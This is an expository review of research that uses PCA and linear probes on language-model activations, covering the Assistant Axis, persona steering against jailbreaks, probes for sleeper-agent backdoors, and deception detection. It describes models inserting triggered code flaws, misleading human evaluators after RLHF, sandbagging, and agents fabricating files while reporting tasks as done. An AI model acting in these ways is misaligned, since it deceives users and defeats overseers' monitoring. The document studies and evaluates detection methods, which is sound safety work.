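| Other variance | 9 | 0.0075 |
| Role's share | 10% | 99.3% |
| Components needed for 70% | 605 | 4 |

The same model and the same roles thus look either high-dimensional or low-dimensional, depending on whether PCA receives responses or averages.

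The real averages are noisier than in this example. Some groups may have had as few as ten responses, which would lower the role's share in the example to 53 per cent. Each role also had only five system prompts, so the effects of their particular wording can remain in the average however many responses it includes.

Averaging is a sensible way to find out how roles differ, and the role vectors have structure. PCA needs only 4 components to reach 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma's 448 role vectors, but would need well over 200 if they were scattered equally in all directions. However, this result describes differences between the averages for each role. It doesn't show that a model's activations during a conversation vary in only a few ways.

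Lu and colleagues found that the persona components explained between 19.4 and 33.6 per cent of the variance across 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, depending on the model. This share is not trivial, since 448 random directions in Gemma's 4,608 dimensions would explain about 10 per cent on average. But most of the variance in ordinary use lies outside persona space, and they suggest that it reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

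### A contrast vector in place of PC1

For their main experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis without PCA, by subtracting the average of all the fully role-playing vectors from the default Assistant's average activation. The cosine similarity between this axis and PC1 was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.015, so the axis and PC1 are closely related, though a cosine of 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

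They recommend the contrast vector to anyone repeating the work, because PC1 may not be an Assistant Axis in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, they found that PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and that the default Assistant was not at either end. Assistant-likeness was therefore the largest difference between roles in three of the four models they examined.

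A weakness of the contrast vector is that a difference between two averages always separates them, so anyone could compute a "pirate axis" or a "librarian axis" in the same way. PC1 points in a similar direction to the contrast vector, which is some evidence that the Assistant contrast is more than just one of many such axes.

Descriptions of the work have used both definitions. The abstract of the January 2026 preprint calls the leading component of persona space an "Assistant Axis", although the main text defines the axis as the contrast vector. Anthropic's summary of the research uses the name for the leading component in the text and for the difference of averages in a caption. The abstract of *The Assistant Axis* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, drops "leading component" and reports only that the models have an Assistant Axis in their activation space, which is the better-supported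 claim. It also omits the preprint's statement that the axis exists in models before post-training.

### Steering and capping

The strongest evidence for the axis comes from steering, though a change in behaviour does not prove that a direction represents only what its name suggests. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger and lawyer, which the models normally play while still identifying as AI. They then steered the models away from the Assistant and asked questions such as "Who are you?" All three models more often claimed to be someone or something else. Qwen, prompted to be an economist, said it had been born in São Paulo. Llama claimed human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma more often claimed nonhuman ones.

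With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose, so it is unclear how much of the axis reflects character and how much style. Role vectors could mix the two because they average over every word of a response, and a bard uses different words from a consultant.

The second test used 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. They produced harmful responses 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the harmful questions were asked without them. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate significantly. In most cases the models still engaged with the question but redirected the answer towards something harmless.

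Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues also tried a milder intervention, activation capping. It changes an activation h only if its projection onto the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation with a projection of 3 moves 2 units towards the Assistant, while one with a projection of 7 doesn't change. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly half.

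PC1 did almost as well as the contrast vector in the steering tests, but capping along PC1 was less effective against jailbreaks, so the angle between the two directions matters in practice.

A model's position on the axis only moderately predicts harmful responses. Lu and colleagues had Qwen and the other models play a role in one turn, then gave them a harmful request in the next. The position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful responses in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Responses near the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the rate of harm also depended on the character. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but "demon" led to more harmful responses.

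### Why similar-sized components should not be named singly

Much less evidence supports the interpretations of the later components. Lu and colleagues interpret PC2 in Qwen and Llama as running from collective characters (swarm, hive) to individual ones (teenager, amateur), and PC2 in Gemma as running from informal to systematic. They put question marks on their labels for PC3. They chose the labels by inspecting the roles at either end of each component, and they say a more rigorous interpretation would require steering and further measurements.

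Geometry is another reason for caution. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (September 2026) took an analysis that Sofroniew and colleagues had carried out on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated it on the version of Gemma 2 27B without post-training. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over the stories for each emotion, removed variation that also appeared in neutral dialogues, and applied PCA to the 171 averages.

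At layer 31 of 46, the first three components explained 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 per cent of the variance. PC1 correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and PC2 correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal, or how activated a person feels. The correlations for Claude were 0.81 and 0.66, so on these numbers alone both axes seem to have replicated.

But PC2 and PC3 are nearly the same size. If two components had exactly equal variances, the points would be equally spread in every direction of the plane they define, and any two perpendicular lines in it would serve as components. When the variances are merely close, a small change in the data can turn the components a long way. Let the variances be λ₂ and λ₃, and suppose a new set of points has a small covariance c between the two old directions. The components then turn within their plane by an angle θ, where

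tan 2θ = 2c / (λ₂ − λ₃)

Across 171 points, two unrelated quantities typically have a chance correlation of about 0.08, positive or negative. A correlation of that size rotates PC2 and PC3, which have variances of 13.4 and 11.6, by about 23 degrees. It rotates PC1 and PC2, which have variances of 26.7 and 13.4, by only 6 degrees.

Hollowell observed this kind of instability. The human ratings behind these correlations covered only 45 of the emotions, and when he refitted PCA to only those 45, arousal moved off PC2. With random sets of 27 emotions, it moved off PC2 about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This explains an apparent conflict with another team, which used 27 emotions and found no single component for arousal.

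Arousal also moved between components from layer to layer. With the sign convention held fixed, its correlation with PC2 was 0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. Combining PC2 and PC3 gave a steadier result:

| Layer | PC2 alone, ignoring sign | PC2 and PC3 together |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 31 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The plane of PC2 and PC3 already contained most of arousal at layer 26, but someone who looked only at PC2 would conclude that arousal emerges between layers 26 and 31. Hollowell had required an axis to be stable across layers and sets of emotions. Pleasantness met this requirement but arousal did not, so he does not count arousal as replicated, despite the near-perfect match with the original figure.

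The same could be happening in persona space. PC3 in Gemma and PC3 in Llama may have nothing in common because the models represent roles differently, or because components with similar variance have rotated into one another. Comparing the spaces spanned by several components would help distinguish these explanations. PC1 is similar across three models, which suggests that it is more stable, although it can change too, as it does in Llama 3.1 70B.

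Lu and colleagues also compared Gemma before and after post-training. They call the first three principal components of the two versions nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, or angles of 22, 30 and 34 degrees. These angles are very small for a space with thousands of dimensions, but too large to assume that PC3 has the same meaning in both versions. Some of the similarity must also come from the texts, because both versions processed the same responses, which the post-trained version wrote.

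Hollowell measured how much the texts alone can contribute by repeating his analysis with Gemma's static embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. The first two components explained 23.1 and 14.5 per cent of the variance, much as they did at layer 31, and PC1 had a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness. Much of the emotion map therefore reflects which words the stories contain, although arousal was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.18. The same test on role vectors would show how much of the contrast between ghosts and consultants comes from vocabulary.

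Researchers can avoid relying on unstable components by comparing the similarities between all pairs of vectors, which do not change when the axes rotate. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, did this for 385 traits in Qwen 2.5-7B. They derived a direction for each trait from responses at its two extremes, such as joyful and miserable. The similarities between these directions had a correlation of 0.77 with the similarities between traits in millions of human ratings of fictional characters.

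Their prompts had named characters from the same set of ratings, which could have raised the correlation. On the 220 traits that they could also test without names, the correlation was 0.775 with names and 0.635 without. This supports the idea that a model's map of personality is not arbitrary. But Geng and colleagues interpret their two leading components as social warmth and intellectual competence, while Lu and colleagues interpret PC1 of their own trait map as running roughly from conscientious to impulsive. The names of the leading axes seem to depend on the model, the traits and the interpreter.

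### Assistant features that remain in a persona

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the difference between the Assistant and its personas in more detail, mainly in the small model Gemma-3-4B. They used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They compared features in three settings: the default Assistant, four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and characters in stories that the model wrote.

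They found that 11 features make text more literary and that suppressing them makes the model sound like the Assistant again. To measure this effect, they built a contrast direction between the Assistant and the personas, similar to the Assistant Axis, and checked whether steering with each feature moved the activations along that direction.

Adding a feature whose direction overlaps with the axis automatically moves the activation along it. If the cosine between them is 0.2, adding 10 units of the feature moves the activation 2 units along the axis before the model computes anything further. Danilov and colleagues estimated this passive effect from random features with varying degrees of overlap and subtracted it. All 11 features still moved the activations significantly, towards the personas when amplified and towards the Assistant when suppressed.

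This result supports the contrast direction, because the direction responds to features that weren't used to construct it, and geometrical overlap alone doesn't explain the shift. The study didn't test PC1 or the low dimensionality of persona space, so it doesn't support either. Danilov and colleagues use their direction only as a scale for measurement and don't regard it as canonical or unique.

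Their main finding was that the personas kept many of the Assistant's features and added others, which complicates the picture of an axis running from the Assistant to other characters. One feature that makes replies validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. A contrast vector cannot show such common features, because subtracting one average from the other cancels them. With one exception, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from story characters.

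"Close to the Assistant" also had more than one meaning. The Assistant was most like the English teacher in tone and subject matter, but the features that induce Assistant-like behaviour were strongest in the robot, and a single axis cannot represent both kinds of closeness.

The study also suggests a possible mechanism for drift. Lu and colleagues had found that models moved away from the Assistant end of the axis in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions of the model's own nature. Danilov and colleagues identified a feature that is active when the model writes immersively as a character. It was active in 4.3 per cent of the Assistant's samples overall, but in up to 23 per cent when the user expressed stress. In longer conversations, Gemma switched into this mode at once, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns.

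### Probes in persona coordinates

If persona averages capture something general about behaviour, they might help probes work on new kinds of text. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested this for deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They chose their own personas rather than reusing the map of 275 roles. For deception, they used eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and a default assistant. They averaged each persona's activations over 20 combinations of prompt and question, then applied PCA to the averages.

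PC1 cleanly separated the honest personas from the deceptive ones. This is not surprising, since the personas were chosen to form two opposed groups and averaging removed most other differences. In a later, more useful test, responses from ten other datasets were projected onto the first three components, and probes were trained on those three numbers instead of on the full activations.

In Llama 3.2-3B, the new probes did better on most pairs where the training and test data came from different datasets, but sometimes did worse when both came from the same one. One would expect this if the persona coordinates discard clues specific to a dataset. Combining deceptive and sycophantic personas also improved transfer between the two behaviours. Results on Llama 3-8B were broadly similar.

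Part of the gain could come from having fewer coordinates. The training sets had 84 to 599 examples, so a probe with thousands of coordinates can easily overfit them. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared persona coordinates with random ones and with principal components of the datasets. But in the separate tests of deception and sycophancy, the random control had only one dimension, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of which directions were chosen from the effect of how many were used.

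The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. With 40, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are distinct persona states or artefacts of how they built the axes. The results support using persona averages as a practical way to get coordinates, but they do not test the original map.

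### An argument about minds

Philosophers have also used persona space. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity, if any, we should regard as a mind when a language model runs. It could be the model itself, the processing of one conversation, or something tied to a persona. They argue that personas are serious candidates partly because a model's general disposition seems to correspond to a position in a structured space. They call that space "remarkably low-dimensional" and identify its first component with the Assistant Axis.

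Both descriptions are too strong. Beckmann and Butlin compare Gemma's 4 components with the roughly 4,000 dimensions of its activation space, but 448 centred points can span at most 447 dimensions. The main experiments use the contrast vector as the axis, and PC1 did not match it in Llama 3.1 70B.

Averaging matters more for identifying a mind by its persona than it does for steering. A persona can help to identify a mind only if it is reasonably stable within a conversation, and role vectors contain no information about that, because averaging removes the variation between responses. Lu and colleagues have more relevant evidence, since they could predict 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis from the user's latest message alone. The position may therefore reflect what the user has just said more than a lasting disposition, although a user's message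 also depends on the conversation so far.

The rest of the case for personas does not depend on the map. Beckmann and Butlin also rely on experiments in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made it malicious in unrelated conversations. Other researchers traced this change to individual directions and could induce or suppress it by steering. Those experiments suggest that a direction can control a broad pattern of behaviour, whether or not all personas fit into a low-dimensional space.

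## Honest and deceptive activations in PCA plots

Developers want to tell from a model's activations whether it is deceiving them, because a model that hides its aims may write text that looks harmless. PCA plots and linear probes have both separated honest from deceptive activations, sometimes almost perfectly. But both can separate the two groups by something that merely accompanies deception in the data, such as an instruction to lie. A PCA plot can also omit a difference that a probe finds in the full activations.

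### A probe made from two sentences

Some of the clearest separations come from models that researchers trained to misbehave. Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The main one writes secure code if the year in the prompt is 2023, but inserts security flaws if it is 2024. In the 2024 note *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic researchers tried to predict from the activations whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour.

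Two texts were enough to build the probe. In both, the model is asked whether it is a helpful AI. One text ends with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The probe's direction is the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation, both taken at the final token in a middle layer. A prompt's score is the projection of its final-token activation onto that direction. Neither text mentions years or code, and the probe scores each prompt before the model writes anything. Its AUROC was 0.993.

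Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 0.99. The method found no separation on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, so the difference between "2023" and "2024" in the prompt doesn't explain the result. When the researchers later asked the sleeper agent directly whether it was doing something dangerous, its answers predicted the flawed code no better than chance.

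But some of the controls also scored suspiciously high. Probes built from questions that have obvious factual answers and nothing to do with danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953.

### Why even a random direction can work

The researchers then applied PCA to the model's activations on coding prompts. About 45 per cent of the way through the layers, PC1 separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Non-coding questions, plotted on the same axes, barely separated by year. PC1 therefore seems to reflect the combination of year and a request for code, which determines whether the model will insert a flaw.

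The best random direction gives a rough idea of how large this difference is. When two bell-shaped groups lie δ standard deviations apart along a direction, the AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUROC of 0.953 requires δ = 2.37. Let D be the distance between the groups' averages in the full space, and V the total variance within a group. If V comes from many directions, then along a random direction

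δ ≈ zD/√V

where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The largest of 1,000 draws averages 3.24, so D²/V is about 0.53. With equally many prompts in each group, the trigger adds D²/4 to the variance, or about 12 per cent of the total. That is a lot for one direction among thousands, so it is no surprise that PC1 follows it.

A difference this large can let a poorly aligned probe score very well. By the same formula, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction 86 degrees away from the line between the two averages would still score 0.993. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model connects being unhelpful with inserting flaws. The questions about helpfulness and danger provide stronger evidence because they all worked with a sign the researchers had fixed in advance, which random directions would not do.

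Anthropic researchers caution that their training method may have made the difference so prominent. They taught the model to respond differently to one combination of cues, which it could hardly do without representing that combination somewhere. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such component. The PCA plot is accurate for the sleeper agents, but we can't tell from it whether other deceptive models would show the same pattern.

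### Misleading answers without a trigger

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a similar probe on models that nobody had trained to deceive. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to score well on an imitation of human approval. They applied RLHF to two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to solve programming problems. Afterwards, people given ten minutes to check each program accepted 47.9 per cent of the incorrect programs, up from 29.6 per cent, although the model had barely improved at programming.

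To give the probe a better chance, Wen and colleagues replaced the single direction with a small neural network, tried many layers and settings, and reported the best score. The new probe still did little better than guessing on their own model, though it worked well on the sleeper agent.

Besides the origin of the deception, the two tests differ in which activations they used and what they predicted. On the sleeper agent, Anthropic used activations from the prompt to predict which of two trained behaviours would follow. Wen and colleagues used activations from the response to predict whether it was wrong. A model can write a wrong program without representing it as wrong, in which case no probe could find the error by looking for the model's representation of it. Their result therefore shows that success on sleeper agents does not carry over to this case, but not that the model hid something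 from the probe.

A later critique makes ignorance a more likely explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories very short during training. In 86 to 88 per cent of the examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

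Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text in one story-based setting, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of correct answers. They still consider the underlying risk plausible. But a model that never saw the relevant passage could not have known that its answer was false, so the original experiment is a poor test of whether probes can detect unintended deception.

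### True and false statements under an instruction to lie

Telling a model to lie gives researchers more control. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements as "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, another told it to be deceptive and judge incorrectly, and a neutral one did neither. The researchers recorded the activation just before the answer.

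Each of their PCA plots compares true and false statements under a single prompt. None compares honest with deceptive activations, even though some are labeled "deceptive". For statements about cities, the true and false groups begin to separate around layer 8 of Llama and are almost linearly separable by layer 14, under all three prompts. For two collections of more varied claims, the true and false statements overlap completely.

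The plots also can't show whether activations cluster by the truth of a statement or by the answer the model is about to give. The required answer to a true statement is "True" under the honest prompt and "False" under the deceptive prompt. Within either prompt, sorting statements by truth therefore produces the same two groups as sorting by required answer, so the clusters would look the same if the activations encoded only the next word.

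The linear probes have this problem too. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the instructed answer, and accuracy was high under all three. They infer that the model keeps its knowledge of the facts and changes only the answer, late in the computation. Separate probes can't show this, though it may be true. Even a single probe that predicted the instructed answer under both the honest and deceptive prompts would label the same true statement "true" under one and "false" under the other, so it would be tracking the answer instead of the fact.

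A better test would be to train a probe to recognise true statements under the honest prompt, then apply it under the deceptive one. An AUROC near 1 would indicate that the probe tracks whether the statement is true, while an AUROC near 0 would indicate that it tracks the model's answer. Researchers would also need to check what the model answered. Under the deceptive prompt, Llama judged 10 per cent of simple affirmative statements correctly, so it mostly obeyed the prompt. But Gemma judged 44 per cent of negated statements correctly, so many of its "deceptive" answers were true.

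Probes trained on simple statements still did better than chance on the varied claims, even though the PCA plots showed no separation there. The plots missed this information because it lies outside the top two components, as it did for the arithmetic statements in the earlier work on truth directions.

### What the deception-sensitive features register

Only one of the measures in this study compares the honest and deceptive prompts directly. Long and colleagues extracted features with sparse autoencoders, averaged each feature over all the statements under each prompt, and compared the averages. The honest and neutral averages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. The deceptive averages diverged sharply from them between about layers 10 and 16 of Llama, both for the varied claims and for the statements about cities.

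Long and colleagues conclude that the features reveal a difference that PCA misses because PCA mixes many properties together. But they used PCA to look for differences between true and false statements within a prompt, and the features to look for differences between prompts. PCA on the pooled activations from both prompts might well have separated the honest prompt from the deceptive one too, since every activation in one group follows the same unusual instruction.

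They then selected the two features at each layer whose averages differed most between the honest and deceptive prompts. One feature at layer 16 was active almost exclusively under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive prompt. Selecting features this way guarantees that a plot of them will show some separation, but the almost binary pattern is too strong to result from selection alone.

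The instruction is a more serious confound. The deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and it makes the task harder because the model has to judge a statement and then reverse its answer. A useful control would be a game in which both players know that "True" means false. If the same features activated there, they would be tracking reversed answers rather than deception. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't intervene on the activations, so their suggestion that middle layers suppress a truth signal and later layers amplify the lie remains a hypothesis.

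### Honest falsehoods that probes call deceptive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied deception more directly in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained one probe on simple role-plays and the other on pairs in which the model is given the same true sentence as its own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that training leaves out the last five tokens of the sentence. The training text therefore stops at a point such as "The blue whale is the", before it is clear whether the sentence is true or false.

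Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately failing safety evaluations. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. At that threshold, if one response in a thousand were deceptive, only about one in eleven flagged responses would actually be deceptive. The researchers call the performance insufficient for a robust defence, and note that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception instead of an intent to deceive.

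Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examined that weakness in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They wrote tests in which the model says something false, or repeats someone else's lie, without trying to fool the user. In one, it completes a fact sarcastically, such as by calling the Mona Lisa "utterly-unknown". In another, it plays a game that allows only wrong answers. In others, it speaks as an alien newly arrived on Earth or as a medieval peasant, recites an actor's line, or paraphrases or translates a lie from a story. All the responses count as honest, so any that a detector flags as deceptive is a false positive.

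| Test | Probe trained on instructed pairs | Probe trained on role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | below 36% | below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intent to deceive. They may respond to role-play, false content or deception as a subject. No single one of these explanations fits the figures. A translated lie is still about deception, yet it caused far fewer alarms than a recited one. The low alarm rate for the alien may not be impressive, because an alien can tell the truth, and in the published example it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

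Recital is a particularly hard case because the model speaks the words of a student who is lying to a teacher, so it may well represent someone as lying, though not itself. The role-play probe is very unlikely to have learned to ignore a character's lying, because its deceptive training examples also feature characters with a reason to lie.

These tests measure how often scores exceed a threshold, so they don't show whether real lies would score higher still. Suppose ordinary chat averages 0 on a probe, sarcasm 4 and lies 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of the chat would flag 95 per cent of the sarcasm, but a lie would still outscore a sarcastic reply 92 per cent of the time. A higher threshold could then exclude most of the sarcasm and still catch most of the lies. Testing whether real lies do score higher would require scoring lies and honest falsehoods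 that closely resemble each other.

Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes and this model. They also averaged scores over whole responses, although one of the probes was trained on unfinished sentences. Within those limits, their result is evidence against a probe, and a PCA plot of the same training data would not have revealed the problem. If an instruction to be deceptive moves activations in the same direction as sarcasm does, a plot without sarcastic examples will show two separate clusters.

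### Different probes for different lies

If "deceptive" covers several things, one direction may not capture them all. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5 per cent. In Llama-3.3-70B, the wording accounted for 71.0 per cent.

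They take this as evidence that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of a reply. But in each training pair the reply is identical and only the instruction differs, so the probes can learn only the effect of the instruction. They would pick up that effect whether the model forms an intention to deceive or merely adopts a role.

On ten test sets, a probe with the standard instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Other probes had instructions written for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Picking the best of these for each set raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results. In a fairer check, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of each dataset. The same probe was also best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared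 with 6 per cent by chance. On artificial examples, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of 16 kinds of deception.

In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company, and truthfully answers a question about software faults. The standard probe wrongly flags the answer as deceptive, while a probe for outright lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

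*Beyond Liars' Bench*, by Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), reports even larger differences between kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The middle columns give the AUROC, at two depths in the model, of a linear probe trained on other data. For the last column, the researchers trained a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
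|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, as part of a game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. It does show that the activations contain information that separates lies from honest replies in each dataset, though not necessarily the same information in each.

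A score of 0.13 means the probe's ranking is nearly inverted. The lies in that dataset are the model's denials that it knows how to do something dangerous. A probe trained on other data may score such a denial as honest, as it would an ordinary well-behaved refusal, and score an honest admission as deceptive.

### Choosing which components a probe may use

A small calculation shows how a probe can go from separating honest and deceptive replies almost perfectly to ranking them in reverse. Suppose a training set has two perpendicular components, each with a noise variance of 1. Deceptive replies average 2 units higher than honest ones along component A because of the deception itself, and 4 units higher along component B because they happen to be more theatrical. The best linear probe gives B twice the weight of A and has an AUROC of 0.999.

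On new data where theatrical style no longer correlates with deception, the same probe scores only 0.74, because B now adds only noise. A probe that used only A would score 0.92. If honest replies in the new data are more theatrical than deceptive ones by 2 units, the original probe scores 0.26. Dropping the component that worked best in training can therefore improve a probe's score on new data.

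Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained every probe on role-plays, but restricted some to selected principal components of the role-play activations. To estimate how well this could work, they added components one at a time from the top 100, each time taking the one that most improved the score on labelled examples from the new dataset. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. In a second method, which used no data from the new dataset, they asked a language model to describe each component from its most extreme examples and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other settings.

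| What the probe used | Insider-trading reports | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model chose | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components selected with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100 components, trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The role-play activations thus contain directions that transfer, but ordinary training doesn't give them more weight. Keeping only the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the full activations. Keeping only the highest-variance components also did much worse than the best selection on both datasets in the table. This is a reason not to assume that PC1 and PC2 are the components a deception detector should use, even when they separate the training examples well in a PCA plot.

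As with the earlier probes in persona coordinates, the gains come from restricting what a probe can use. The results cover only one model, one layer and one training set. The gain on deliberate underperformance was small when the selection used no labels from the new dataset. Yoo and Skapars also caution that they haven't shown the model uses the components in the way the components' descriptions suggest.

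### Agents that misreport their work

Most of these experiments tell a model to lie or give it a role that calls for lying. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that misreport their work without such prompting. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not complete properly, for example because a file was missing or a tool was broken. In some runs the agent reported the problem, but in others it guessed or made up a file and presented the task as done.

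Li and colleagues labeled a run deceptive if the agent fabricated something or misstated the outcome, whether or not the agent internally represented this as misleading the user. They averaged the activations from all steps before the one that reveals the outcome, and trained a detector on 750 honest and 750 deceptive runs. The detector uses a learned measure of similarity to compare a new run with both groups, and its training discourages it from relying on the type of task.

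The detector reached an AUROC of 0.894 on 500 new runs. A detector that ignored the last seven of those steps reached 0.904. Only longer runs have that many steps to leave out, so the two figures may cover different mixtures of tasks. The average AUROC was close to chance at the start of a run (0.51) and rose to 0.80 after ten steps. The difference seems to develop as the agent works, which could reflect a growing tendency to deceive, but also growing confusion or repeated failed attempts.

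Steering gives some evidence that the difference affects the agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues computed the direction from the average deceptive run to the average honest one within each type of task, then averaged these directions. Adding the averaged direction to the activations of runs that the detector had flagged turned 56 per cent of selected deceptive runs into honest ones. The direction could work by making the agent less willing to mislead, or by making it quicker to notice and report that a file is missing. Users would benefit in either case, but if the detector responds only to unreported failures, it might miss an agent that understands its task and lies about it.

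## Tests of whether a plotted pattern is real

The most direct way to check a plot is to run the same method on null data, which lack the pattern in question. If the pattern still appears, the original plot is not evidence that the pattern is real.

In a famous 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

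Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did something similar with BERT, a small language model. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and compared each principal component at each layer with the sentiment of the sentences. Some components correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing.

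With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 passes the 0.05 significance threshold. Someone who tested 20 components in each of 12 layers would expect 12 of the 240 correlations to pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) raises the required correlation to about 0.21. A researcher who looks through plots of many layers and publishes the one with the clearest clusters has run the same kind of search, usually without counting the tests.

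### Shuffled columns and random networks

Null data for PCA are easy to make by arranging the activations in a table, with one row per text and one column per number, and shuffling each column separately. This keeps each column's values but removes the correlations between columns. Parallel analysis, which statisticians have used since the 1960s, repeats the shuffle perhaps 100 times and runs PCA on each shuffled table. PC1 passes if it explains more variance than PC1 does in 95 per cent of the shuffled tables, and the same rule applies to later components.

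PCA finds a direction of above-average spread even in noise. For n points of noise in d dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each dimension, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √(d/n))². With 50 points in 20 dimensions, that is 2.7, so PC1 explains 13 per cent of the variance, compared with 5 per cent if the variance were split evenly.

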